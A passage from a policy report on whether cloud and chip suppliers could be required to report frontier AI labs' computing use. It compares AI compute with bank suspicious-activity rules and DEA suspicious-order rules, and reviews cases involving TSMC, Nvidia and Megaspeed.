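Other suppliers' disclosures were just as inconsistent. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of debt tied to Anthropic's chips. It called the beneficiary "a customer" in its SEC filing but named Anthropic in a press release. Amazon reported the value of its stake in Anthropic but referred to the two companies' very large chip deal only as an "amended commercial arrangement". Before Anthropic published its prospectus, Amazon and Google reported its two largest cloud contracts in their filings only as part of larger totals.

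A private lab publishes even less. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through reporting by the journalist Ed Zitron rather than through a filing. They showed that OpenAI depended heavily on one supplier, with about half of its $34 billion in costs going to Microsoft, but they didn't show how it divided its chips between research and products.

### The unfinished rule on foreign cloud customers

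In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. The companies would also have had to report to Commerce when a foreign customer's work could produce a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks. The rule would not have required them to report an American lab for training the same model.

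Commerce does not appear to have finalised the rule. Gottheimer's January 2026 draft would have required checks on foreign cloud customers, which would have made little sense if Commerce already required them. The rule rested on two presidential orders, one on cybersecurity that President Trump issued in his first term, and the Biden order behind the AI training reports, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, wrote in September 2025 that the second Trump administration had suggested it supported the identity checks.

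The model law in Ramzanali's paper would give Commerce 90 days to finish the rule but remove the AI training reports from it. He cites comments in which research and civil liberties groups argued that the reports did not address a proven risk and could not work in practice. The government would then have better information about who was renting American computing power, but no new information about how they were using it.

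### A scheme that would include American labs

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a wider duty that would cover American customers too. It would apply to any customer whose total computing passed a threshold, which they suggested setting at about the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-4. A cloud company would verify the customer's identity and owners, and ask what, in general terms, the computing was for.

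The company would then monitor the customer's use for purchases beyond "the expected scope of the stated project" and for activity that didn't match the stated purpose, such as training on machines rented to run finished models. It could do this with billing records and other high-level data, without reading any code.

A mismatch could lead the cloud company to reassess the customer, but the company would report the customer to the government only if it matched a "high-risk" profile, which the government would define. Most of the suggested signs of high risk concern sanctions, unclear funding or ties to countries of concern. But a request for far more computing power than developers typically use for the most advanced models is also a suggested sign, and it could apply to an American lab.

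The rush order would add 300,000 chips to the lab's million, which might match that description, depending on what other labs were ordering and how officials defined "far more". The quiet shift would be harder to catch because it involves no purchase, and the cloud company would probably miss any of the extra research that ran as inference. Egan and Heim deliberately left inference out of their proposal, though they thought governments might want to oversee it later.

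The threshold is now of little use for detecting a change at a frontier lab. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A million chips that each performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second would do that many in about 14 hours. Egan and Heim expected officials to adjust the threshold regularly, but even a much higher one would only identify the biggest customers, who are already known. The comparison with a stated project is more useful, but officials would need to insist on a precise statement, such as the share of chips a lab planned to use for research in the next quarter.

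Egan and Heim expected some help from the industry because Microsoft had already called for a know-your-customer programme in its 2023 paper *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. That support suggests that a hyperscaler would tolerate identity checks on big AI customers, since it has to negotiate such large contracts anyway. It is only weak evidence that Microsoft would accept a duty to report a sudden rise in OpenAI's research, because a report could reduce the value of its own investment in OpenAI. Egan and Heim also advised the government to bring in outside experts to keep the industry from controlling its regulator.

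### What lawmakers proposed in 2026

Recent proposals on domestic AI research mostly place the duty to report on the lab. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026, would require developers to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days of discovering them. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) adds that Commerce would have to pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders within 48 hours. A lab that was just doing much more research might have no incident to report.

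According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, a more relevant plan, published in October by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. This could reveal that AI had started to do more of a lab's research, even if the lab's orders for computing power hadn't changed. But the information would come from the lab, so the government would still want a supplier's figures to check it against.

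The European Union also relies on the developer. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10<sup>25</sup> operations in training. The company that rents out the chips has no matching duty.

Proposals aimed at suppliers and investors still focus on foreigners. The Cloud Security Act would allow, but not require, cloud companies to report some foreign customers. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), a proposed rule open for comment until 7 December, would require American investors to notify the Treasury of certain deals with foreign technology companies. Amazon's investment in Anthropic would not have to be reported, because Anthropic is American.

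The table applies the two invented events to the main duties and proposals.

| Duty | Status | Would it reveal the quiet shift? | Would it reveal the rush order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for chips in data centers that serve Chinese companies | In force | No | No |
| Exporter's report on chips for US companies in five countries | In force | No | Only chips going to those countries |
| Supplier's published accounts | In force | No | Months later, perhaps only in a total |
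| Commerce rule on foreign cloud customers | Proposed in 2024 | No | No |
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Proposed in 2023 | Perhaps, if the new research is training | Perhaps, if officials count it as high-risk |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill from 2026 | Only if the lab finds a danger or has an incident | Same |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan | Proposed in 2026 | Perhaps, from the lab itself | Perhaps, if AI research caused it |

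The existing duties mainly cover foreign customers and information that investors need. The exceptions are useful but small. An exporter's report might mention an American lab's chips in Brazil, and TeraWulf publicly disclosed a large site in Kentucky in a filing. Both examples concern the capacity a lab is acquiring. No duty in the table that is already in force would require a supplier to report that an American lab had changed what it uses its chips for.

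### Arguments over a wider duty

Cost is probably the easiest objection to answer. Cloud companies already count chip-hours for billing, and Egan and Heim expected a high threshold to affect only a few customers of a few large providers. Today's frontier labs spend billions of dollars a year on computing, so even a team of 20 people checking their accounts would add little to the price. The cost would rise sharply if the duty covered thousands of ordinary companies.

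Privacy is a more serious problem. Egan and Heim cite the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple over access to a customer's phone as evidence of how strongly technology companies resist such demands. They answer that chip-hours and cluster layouts reveal nothing about a customer's code or data. That answer holds if the government only measures how much computing a lab does. But the government would need more detailed records, such as network traffic over time, to tell research from serving customers, and those records could reveal when a lab was preparing a new model. A law could limit who saw the records and forbid their publication. It would also have to override the Stored Communications Act's ban on volunteering customer records.

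Egan and Heim accept that customers who value privacy might move to countries with weaker rules if the United States acted alone. They propose working with allies, and point out that American companies own most of the world's largest data centers. The risk seems smaller for today's frontier labs than for new ones, which would have more freedom to choose where they get computing power. Anthropic, for example, can't easily abandon its cloud commitments or find a million spare chips in another country.

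A lab could avoid a duty on cloud companies more easily by staying in the United States and running its own machines at a dedicated site. Egan and Heim anticipated this and suggested that the scheme might eventually cover hardware suppliers and companies' internal computing. They thought the president would probably have to issue a new order to give the Commerce Department that authority.

Critics may also worry that regulators would receive more reports than they could read, a complaint also made about reporting by banks. That would depend on how many customers the duty covered. If it covered 20 large AI customers with four suppliers each, and every supplier ran one automatic check a week with a 3% false-alarm rate, regulators would receive about 125 false reports a year, which a small office could investigate. If it covered 5,000 customers with one supplier each, they would receive 7,800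 from the same check.

Real growth could cause more trouble than false alarms. A rule requiring a report whenever a lab's contracted computing power doubled in three months would probably have flagged Anthropic repeatedly in early 2026, even if customer demand explained the increase. Officials who received such reports every quarter might stop taking them seriously. A quarterly table of figures would suit this industry better than alarms, because officials could compare quarters and decide for themselves which changes needed an explanation.

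### Can a part-owner be a reliable reporter?

Egan and Heim modelled their scheme on banking, but banks don't usually own large stakes in the customers they check. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic, so it would lose about $12.4 billion if an honest report lowered Anthropic's value by $85 billion. A legal duty to report would protect Amazon from most claims that it had broken a promise of confidentiality, but not from that loss.

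The wording of the duty would therefore matter a great deal. If the law required Amazon to report "unusual" demand, an executive could decide in good faith that a surge was consistent with Anthropic's rapid growth, which would be hard to disprove. If Amazon instead had to report the number of chip-hours Anthropic used each month, a false figure would contradict its own invoices and could send the person who signed the report to prison. Where SEC rules left room for judgement, Amazon, Broadcom, CoreWeave and SpaceX made very different choices about what to say in their filings, so a duty that relied on their judgement would probably produce equally uneven reports.

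A vague duty would also let Microsoft, which has much more money in OpenAI than in Anthropic, justify reporting Anthropic while lawfully overlooking OpenAI. Fixed figures would make such favoritism harder, as long as every supplier reported every large lab on the same dates. A lab would then have no reason to treat a report as a betrayal, so the supplier would be less likely to lose the lab as a customer.

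Officials could also compare a lab's figures with those of its suppliers. If a lab declared that it had used 700 million chip-hours in a month and its four suppliers reported a total of 600 million, someone would have to explain the difference. This check would catch a mistake or a lie by one company, but it would fail if the lab and its part-owner agreed on the same false figure. An outside auditor could compare the figures with invoices and electricity bills, much as auditors already check the revenue in a company's accounts. Egan and Heim suggest rewards for whistleblowers as another safeguard, since an employee may know that a figure is wrong and own very few shares.

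Ramzanali's model law would reduce the conflict of interest by forbidding large cloud companies to use private information about a customer's cloud use for any business decision except running or improving the cloud service. Amazon could still measure Anthropic's computing in order to bill for it, but could not use the figures to plan its own models. The paper also calls for structural separation, which would force cloud companies to give up some of their ties to other businesses. Separation would be much harder to get through Congress, and a separated cloud company might know less about why a lab wants more chips.

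None of these safeguards depends on trusting the owner's judgement. This matters for Google, which would have to report on Google DeepMind if a wider duty covered internal computing. Officials would have no invoice from an independent seller to compare with Google's figures, so they would need an auditor or inspector with access to the data centers.

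## How reporting duties work for banks and drug wholesalers

American banks have had to report suspicious customers for decades, which is why Egan and Heim took banking as their model. Drug wholesalers have had a similar duty since 1971. Their rule is a closer match for an AI lab's sudden demand for computing power because it concerns the size and pattern of a customer's orders. Banks send the government more reports than it can read, but several wholesalers sent almost none as opioid addiction spread.

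### What a bank has to do

Banks send suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Suppose a bakery that normally deposits $8,000 a week receives $200,000 from a company abroad and sends all of it to a third country the next day. The bank's software raises an alert, and an analyst looks for an innocent explanation, such as the owner having sold a shop.

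The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires a bank to report a transaction that involves at least $5,000, may be relevant to a violation of the law, and meets one of several tests. One test is that the money may come from crime, and another is that the customer may be trying to evade the reporting rules. A third is that the transaction is out of character for the customer and the bank can find no reasonable explanation. This third test closely resembles the definition of unusual demand, because both compare what a customer does with what the seller expected.

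The bank has 30 days to report after it first detects the facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. If the laundering is still going on, it must also phone the authorities immediately. It must keep the supporting documents for five years.

Nobody at the bank may tell the bakery about the report. If the bakery later sues and demands a copy, the bank has to refuse and inform FinCEN. This ban on "tipping off" stops suspects from moving their money and makes the bank less likely to lose a customer by filing a report.

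A safe harbour in the U.S. Code (2017) protects a bank and its staff from liability under federal law, state law or "any contract" for making a report and for not telling the customer about it. Most American courts treat this immunity from lawsuits as total, even for a malicious report, according to Money Laundering News' *Just How Safe Is the SAR Safe Harbor Provision* (2018), although prosecutors can still charge a bank that knowingly files a false report.

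A cloud company's lawyers would welcome the same wording, because it would block a claim under the Stored Communications Act as well as a claim for breach of contract. But the law protects a bank's voluntary report only if it concerns a "possible violation of law or regulation", and a lab that speeds up its research may not be violating either.

### What happens to the reports

Banks and other financial companies filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That is about 13,000 a day. FinCEN does not say what share of the reports investigators use.

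The best available estimate of how often investigators use banks' reports is old and comes from the banks. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, found that participating banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 reports. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. Together, these figures suggest that roughly one alert in 600 led to an inquiry. The true rate of use is probably higher, since an investigator can read a report without contacting the bank.

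According to FinCEN, 11.7% of the criminal investigations that the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), opened in 2025 began with a filing from a financial company. Most of those filings were suspicious activity reports. But in 88.6% of the investigations, the main suspect already appeared in at least one filing. The reports therefore seem much more useful for looking up known suspects than for finding new ones.

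Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, is harsher in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (2026). He estimates that only about 275 IRS investigations began with a report in 2025, and argues that officials who already have a suspect should get a warrant. His estimate leaves out the FBI and other agencies because FinCEN doesn't publish how many of their cases began with a report.

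Banks also report every cash transaction above $10,000, whether or not it looks suspicious. They and other companies filed 21.5 million of these reports in 2025. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's main database to access only about 5.4% of the reports filed between 2014 and 2023.

Banks file so many reports partly to protect themselves, since a missing report can lead to a fine, while an unnecessary one takes some staff time and carries almost no legal risk. John Hurley, the Treasury official responsible for financial intelligence, told compliance staff in September 2025 that regulatory pressure had produced more and more "not so useful" reports (Hurley (2025), in *Remarks by Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Intelligence John K. Hurley*). He added that banks were spending hours documenting why they had decided not to file, which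 no rule requires. Adams & Reese, a law firm that advises banks, acknowledges in *SAR Quality Over Quantity* that many reports described conduct that was unusual but lawful and left out the context an investigator would need.

This defensive filing is expensive. In a June 2026 letter, two members of Congress put the yearly cost of complying with the Bank Secrecy Act at $59 billion and complained that much of the effort went into "liability mitigation" (Orrick, 2026). Regulators issued guidance in October 2025 to reduce unnecessary filings (JD Supra, *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*), and under rules they proposed in 2026 they would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026).

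### TD Bank saves money by not looking

A bank can also avoid filing reports by failing to monitor its customers. Fortune (2024) reported that TD Bank, the tenth-largest US bank, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to money laundering conspiracy and other offences and agreed to pay about $3.1 billion in penalties.

TD Bank left 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024, according to the Justice Department's announcement, reprinted in the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. Senior executives had ordered budgets kept flat from year to year, even as the bank's profits and risks grew.

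Compliance managers had little reason to object. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), two of the most senior described running the programme on a flat budget as an "accomplishment" in their annual self-assessments. In one large fraud, the bank began filing reports only after law enforcement inquired in 2021, and those reports covered about 1% of the suspicious activity.

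The $3.1 billion in penalties equaled roughly 16 months of the bank's profit, based on its 2023 profit of about $2.3 billion. FinCEN had already fined the bank $37.5 million in 2013 for failing to report a different fraud, and that fine evidently changed little. The later penalties look less severe when spread over the decade of violations, at a little over $300 million a year. But the investigation led the bank to nearly double its anti-money-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024, before it had paid any of the $3.1 billion.

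The law also made TD Bank's ignorance a poor defence. Prosecutors can seek up to $500,000 for every day that a bank lacks a working anti-money-laundering programme (*Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks Announcing TD Bank's Guilty Plea*). They don't have to prove that someone noticed a particular transaction and kept quiet about it. A similar rule for compute suppliers would remove the advantage of not analysing a customer's usage.

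### Orders of unusual size

Companies that distribute opioids and other controlled drugs must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). A federal rule, 21 CFR 1301.74(b), requires them to run a system that detects suspicious orders and to inform DEA when they discover one. According to the rule's text on FindLaw, suspicious orders include those that are unusually large, depart substantially from the normal pattern, or are unusually frequent. Congress has since written the same definition into a statute, according to DEA guidance.

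The definition does not mention crime, so a wholesaler may have to report an order because it is unusually large, even if the pharmacy turns out to have a good reason for it. Healthcare Packaging's *Reporting Suspicious Orders to the DEA* quotes a DEA official who gave a sudden fivefold increase in volume as an example. Anthropic's purchase commitments rose almost that much in the first half of 2026, so a similar rule for computing power would probably have covered them.

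The wording is very open to dispute because it doesn't define what is normal. *Making the Right Call*, by the consulting firm Analysis Group, objects that DEA provided little guidance in almost 50 years. The law firm Frier Levitt points out that DEA's 2008 settlement with McKesson, one of the three largest American wholesalers, excused the company from reporting an order if a detailed review found a legitimate purpose, yet DEA later penalised it for not reporting orders that matched the three-part definition.

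DEA tried to clarify the duty in a proposed rule, *Suspicious Orders of Controlled Substances* (2020). A wholesaler that doubted an order would have had seven days to resolve its suspicions before shipping it. If it couldn't, it would have had to refuse the order and report it.

### What McKesson did, and what it paid

McKesson failed to report orders so large that vague wording cannot explain the failure. A House committee found in 2018 that the company had shipped an average of 9,650 hydrocodone pills a day in 2007 to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people. Over a month, that was about 36 times the company's own limit of 8,000 pills.

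McKesson paid $13.25 million in 2008 to settle claims that it had failed to report suspicious orders, including very large ones from internet pharmacies. It promised to improve its monitoring. Over the next five years, its Colorado warehouse filled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs and reported 16 of them as suspicious, all from one customer it had recently dropped. McKesson paid another $150 million in 2017 and suspended some sales from four warehouses.

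Thousands of state and local governments also sued over the costs of addiction. In a settlement that took effect in 2022, McKesson and its two main competitors, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years without admitting wrongdoing. McKesson's share was about $8 billion.

McKesson's accounts do not show what it earned from opioids, so the table compares each payment with the company's total profit in the financial year when the settlement was made or took effect.

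| Settlement | McKesson's payment | Company profit that year | Time needed to earn the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $13.25 million | $1.0 billion | 5 days |
| 2017 | $150 million | $5.1 billion | 11 days |
| 2022 | About $8 billion | $1.1 billion | About 7 years |

The first two payments were too small to matter much to a company of this size. The third was large enough to matter, but it came from lawsuits over the harm rather than fines for failing to report, and it came more than a decade after the orders from Kermit.

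### Why the staff kept quiet

Prosecutors charged Rochester Drug Cooperative, a smaller wholesaler, in 2019. Between 2012 and 2016 it had filled more than 1.5 million orders for controlled drugs and reported four as suspicious. Prosecutors counted at least 2,000 suspicious orders. The company admitted that senior managers had told compliance staff not to report certain pharmacies because the DEA would probably investigate them and shut them down.

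The chief executive, Laurence Doud, had a personal financial interest in sales. His pay more than doubled during those years, to over $1.5 million. A jury convicted him of conspiracy, and a judge sentenced him to 27 months in prison.

McKesson's internal guidance, which emerged in the opioid lawsuits, told staff to avoid the word "suspicious" in their messages, because calling a customer suspicious would oblige the company to stop selling to it and notify DEA. Masters Pharmaceutical had software that held unusual orders for checking, but court records show that employees often deleted held orders or reduced them to fit within the limit, and then reported nothing. DEA revoked the company's registration, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in June 2017, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *DEA's manufacturer and distributor data-collection requirements are changing*.

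The wholesalers argue in their defence that doctors wrote the prescriptions. A federal judge in West Virginia accepted this argument in 2022, ruling that the three largest companies had not caused the local epidemic and had kept reasonable monitoring systems. An appeals court overturned that judgment in October 2025. A cloud company could make a similar argument about an AI lab, since ordinary customer demand can explain almost any order for chips.

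Owning the customer did not make a distributor more willing to report. Walgreens supplied its pharmacies from its own warehouses, and in 2013 it paid $80 million to settle claims that included a Florida warehouse's failure to report suspicious orders from Walgreens stores. This is the closest parallel to Google supplying chips to Google DeepMind. It also gives reason to doubt that Amazon would report Anthropic, though Amazon owns a much smaller share of Anthropic.

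### What made sellers report

Banks and wholesalers both had written rules on when to report, but the banks' duty came with a safe harbour, which protected them from lawsuits over their reports, and with frequent inspections. It is hard to tell which of these mattered most. The text of the drug rule contains no such protection, yet the people in the Rochester and McKesson records worried about losing sales rather than about pharmacies suing them. A safe harbour probably helps most when a company is willing to report but its lawyers are holding it back.

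Penalties had a more obvious effect. TD Bank and McKesson each paid a modest penalty, continued much as before, and later paid more than 50 times as much. The threat of losing a licence is stronger still, because a wholesaler can't sell controlled drugs without a DEA registration. A cloud company doesn't need a comparable licence to rent chips to an American lab.

The reporting trigger affected both the number and quality of reports. Banks needed no judgement to report a fixed fact, such as a cash payment above $10,000. When the law required reports of anything suspicious, nervous banks reported too much, while wholesalers with valuable customers reported too little.

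Reporting doesn't help if the agency ignores the reports. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2019 that DEA's central database of suspicious orders had held reports from only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors, because most companies sent theirs to local field offices. According to 2024 DEA slides, companies must now report to the central system.

DEA could also have used the opioid sales reports that manufacturers and wholesalers already had to file through a separate system called ARCOS. These gave the agency figures on the shipments to Kermit whether or not McKesson considered them suspicious. This weakens the case for relying on a quarterly table of each lab's compute. Such a table would avoid the wholesalers' excuses, but someone at the agency would still have to notice an unusual number and act on it.

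### Where compute suppliers differ

A government would find it much easier to read reports about AI labs. In the earlier example of 20 large AI customers with four suppliers each, the suppliers would file 320 quarterly tables a year, which a few analysts could read. Officials would also know every customer by name, so they could use the tables the way IRS investigators use bank reports, to check facts about someone who already interests them.

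Suppliers of computing power are less willing to report customers because they have so few. A bank with millions of accounts can lose a suspicious bakery's business without noticing, and McKesson could have lost the pharmacy in Kermit almost as easily. Microsoft, by contrast, might earn nearly a quarter of its cloud revenue from OpenAI. If drug wholesalers stayed silent to keep customers who brought in a tiny part of their income, a supplier of computing power has a far stronger reason to stay silent.

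Existing penalties are small compared with what a supplier that owns part of an AI lab could lose by reporting it. In the earlier example, Amazon would lose about $12.4 billion on its stake if an honest report lowered Anthropic's value by $85 billion. TD Bank's penalties came to a quarter of that, and a fine of $500,000 a day would take 68 years to add up to $12.4 billion. To have much effect, a fine would have to grow with the size of the supplier or its contracts. A prison sentence like Doud's could deter executives at a supplier of any size, since few would go to prison to protect their employer's investment.

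The most important difference is that money laundering is a crime and fast research is not. A reporting duty triggered by suspected lawbreaking, like the one for banks, would therefore work poorly for AI, because a supplier could always decide that a lab's surge in demand was unrelated to any violation of the law. The drug rule is a better model because it is triggered by the order itself, though Congress accepted that rule in a trade where diverting the product was already illegal. Lawmakers who copied it for AI would have to explain why the government needed to know about lawful research and extend the safe harbour to reports in which nobody suspects an offence.

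In one respect, the lawfulness of the research makes reporting easier. Banks can report a transaction and still process it and profit from it, which BuzzFeed News described as a loophole. That is a serious weakness for drugs and dirty money, but a compute supplier would have no reason to cut off a lab it reported, so a law could require the report without affecting the contract. The supplier would keep its revenue unless the lab left or the government intervened, and its staff would not have to fear, as McKesson's did, that identifying a problem would end the sale.

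The ban on tipping off is less useful here, because a lab with only a few suppliers could guess who had reported it. Requiring every supplier to report on the same date would remove the need to hide who had filed. The government would still have to keep the figures from the lab's competitors, including suppliers that build their own models.

Hurley asked his audience of compliance staff how to make helping the government "financially the smart thing for your shareholders". The opioid settlement offers a partial answer. It bars the wholesalers' sales staff, who have a financial interest in the sale, from influencing decisions about suspicious orders. A cloud company could likewise bar the team that manages Anthropic's account from influencing its reports, but executives who own shares in the cloud company would still have a financial interest in the sale.

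The settlement also created an independent clearinghouse that combines data from the three wholesalers, so a pharmacy can no longer hide its total purchases by dividing them among suppliers. Banks have a looser system, in which the law allows more than 7,200 registered companies to share information about possible money laundering. FinCEN counted about 65,000 suspicious activity reports in 2025 that mentioned such sharing, little more than 1% of the total. This suggests that permission alone produces little cooperation, and that a clearinghouse for data on AI labs' computing would probably have to be compulsory.

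## What chip and cloud companies have done when they had something to tell

Chip and cloud companies have a much shorter record than banks and drug wholesalers, because governments only recently began to care who was using chips and cloud services. Five cases between 2017 and 2026 are documented well enough to compare. No supplier in these cases told a government about a frontier lab's use of computing power. The closest event was Jassy's warning to the Treasury Secretary in June 2026, which was about a flaw in Claude, not the number of chips Anthropic was using.

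### TSMC reports a chip that reached Huawei

TSMC makes chips that other companies design, so it knows exactly what it has made but often not who ends up using it. Since 2020, US export rules have barred it from making advanced chips for the Chinese technology company Huawei without a licence. In October 2024, TSMC learned that one of its chips was inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. The research firm TechInsights had taken the processor apart and told TSMC before publishing its findings, The Japan Times (2024) reported.

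TSMC reacted quickly. Taiwan's economic ministry said the company had shipped nothing to the customer since 11 October, according to Fortune (2024), and a Taiwanese official quoted by Asia Times dated the incident to the same day. TSMC notified the US Commerce Department and the Taiwanese government before Bloomberg reported the discovery on 22 October, but it did not give the ministry the customer's name.

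The ministry described the customer as an "old client", so TSMC was giving up established business. It also risked punishment because it had made the chip. Wccftech's *TSMC Confirms It Notified US About Shipping Chip To Banned Company* (2025), relaying Reuters, names the customer as the Chinese firm Sophgo and puts the possible fine at $1 billion. TSMC earned about $36 billion in 2024, so that fine would have equaled about ten days' profit.

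TSMC had little to gain by staying silent. TechInsights had the evidence and was about to publish it, so discovery was almost certain, and export authorities tend to reduce penalties for companies that disclose a violation themselves. TSMC apparently came forward before any official asked, so this counts as flagging, but the whole industry would soon have known anyway.

TSMC later cooperated with the authorities' requests for more information and documents, according to Taipei Times (2025). It disclosed the episode in its 2024 annual report. In a passage quoted by the newsletter techsoda, the company argued that its place in the supply chain limits what it can learn about final users, so it can't fully ensure that nobody will divert its chips.

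The US government has since weakened that excuse. A new rule bars chip factories from judging a design's performance by the specifications the customer provides, according to Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*. TSMC reportedly responded by pausing shipments to Chinese designers, who now have to prove that their chips comply. If the report is right, TSMC could demand better evidence from its customers once it was no longer legally allowed to rely on their word.

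### Nvidia and the cryptocurrency boom

Cryptocurrency miners earn coins by using computers to verify transactions. In 2017, many did this on graphics chips that Nvidia had designed for video games. The SEC (2022) found that Nvidia had information showing that miners accounted for a significant part of the growth in its gaming sales in two consecutive quarters of its 2018 financial year, which ended in January 2018.

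Nvidia told investors that its gaming sales had grown but not why. It did say that demand from cryptocurrency miners had increased sales in other parts of its business. The SEC thought this statement made the omission misleading, because it gave the impression that mining had little effect on gaming.

An honest explanation could have hurt Nvidia's share price. Mining demand rises and falls with cryptocurrency prices, so investors would have valued sales to miners less than sales to gamers. When those prices fell in 2018, unsold gaming chips piled up, and in November Nvidia's shares lost more than a quarter of their value in two days.

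Nvidia settled with the SEC in May 2022, more than four years after the quarters in question. It paid $5.5 million without admitting or denying the findings. Its profit for the 2018 financial year was about $3 billion, so the penalty equaled roughly 16 hours of profit. Shareholders also sued, and in December 2024 the Supreme Court let their case continue.

The SEC's order, in an extract published by NYU Law, adds that Nvidia failed to maintain adequate disclosure controls, the procedures that get facts from the employees who know them to the people who write a company's public reports. The finding doesn't establish whether someone decided to hide the miners' role or the information never reached the people writing the reports. Either failure could happen at a cloud company if its engineers knew about a lab's research and its lawyers didn't.

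This case is the best evidence that a chip designer can know why demand has risen even though it doesn't run the machines. Nvidia reported correct sales figures but left out who was buying the chips and why. A cloud company could similarly report strong growth in AI revenue and credit the popularity of its customers' products, while knowing that one lab's research had caused the increase.

The comparison is limited because Nvidia could have told investors about the miners without revealing any single customer's secrets, while a cloud company with one very large AI customer could hardly explain a surge in demand without identifying the lab. Nvidia also had a legal duty to explain its results to investors, but no equivalent duty to tell a government what its customers were doing.

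### Nvidia and Megaspeed

Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys its AI chips, are much harder to judge, because the accounts conflict and a criminal investigation is still open. US officials suspect Megaspeed of smuggling chips into China.

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity, according to its joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. That month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said publicly that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. The statement does not mention any warning from Nvidia before investigators approached it.

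Nvidia's later statements to officials are in dispute. According to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), Nvidia gave officials a count of the chips Megaspeed had bought through Nvidia's hardware partners, and Bloomberg found that the count was 50,000 too low. Nvidia also told Washington that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. In November 2025, Nvidia said its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. A month later, it said that it had checked more warehouses and that they held the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips were there.

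Megaspeed still imported at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after the ban, according to Malaysian trade records that Bloomberg examined. The chips were worth about $787 million, or roughly $45,000 each. Nvidia says that the ban is still in place and that the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send parts and replacement components.

None of this proves that Nvidia concealed anything. It may not have known its count was wrong, because its partners may hold many of the relevant sales records. The imported chips could also have come from a server maker or reseller that already had them, since a ban on Nvidia's own sales does not recall chips in circulation. But if Nvidia could honestly miscount one customer's chips by 50,000 while investigators were asking about them, officials should not assume that any single supplier's figures for an AI lab are complete.

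Nvidia had more to lose than Megaspeed's orders. Proof of large-scale smuggling would strengthen the case for compulsory location checks and for tighter export controls, which could reduce its sales in many countries. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to verify where they are. That August, Nvidia argued that building backdoors or kill switches into chips would help hackers. In December it described optional software that data center operators could install to monitor their chips, including their location. A customer that wanted to hide its chips could leave the software off, and Nvidia would have no data from it to report.

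The investigation became controversial in November 2026, when The New York Times reported that Nvidia's general counsel had emailed the Commerce Department's agents in August 2025, saying that a senior official had given permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined to meet. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some officials thought the contact could taint the investigation. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

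The two departments published their joint statement a week later, partly to correct what they called inaccurate information. They said the Justice Department took the lead after officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive in June 2025, and they did not mention the emails. The accounts agree that the case moved to the Justice Department but differ on why. If the newspaper described the emails accurately, they show that a large supplier can reach the officials above the agents questioning it. A frontier lab's suppliers have similar access to officials.

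Prosecutors have since sent Nvidia subpoenas about Megaspeed and the alleged diversion of products made by Super Micro Computer, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe*, which cites Bloomberg. A subpoena doesn't mean that prosecutors suspect the company that receives it. Nvidia's board has also opened an independent investigation into Huang, who admitted a relationship with the Megaspeed executive whom officials had interviewed.

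Under the Trump administration, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. These are only charges, but it is now hard to maintain that there is no evidence of diversion. It is less clear what Nvidia knew when Huang said there was none. The company should at least have known from the request for records that same month that investigators suspected one of its customers.

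### Microsoft checks a military customer

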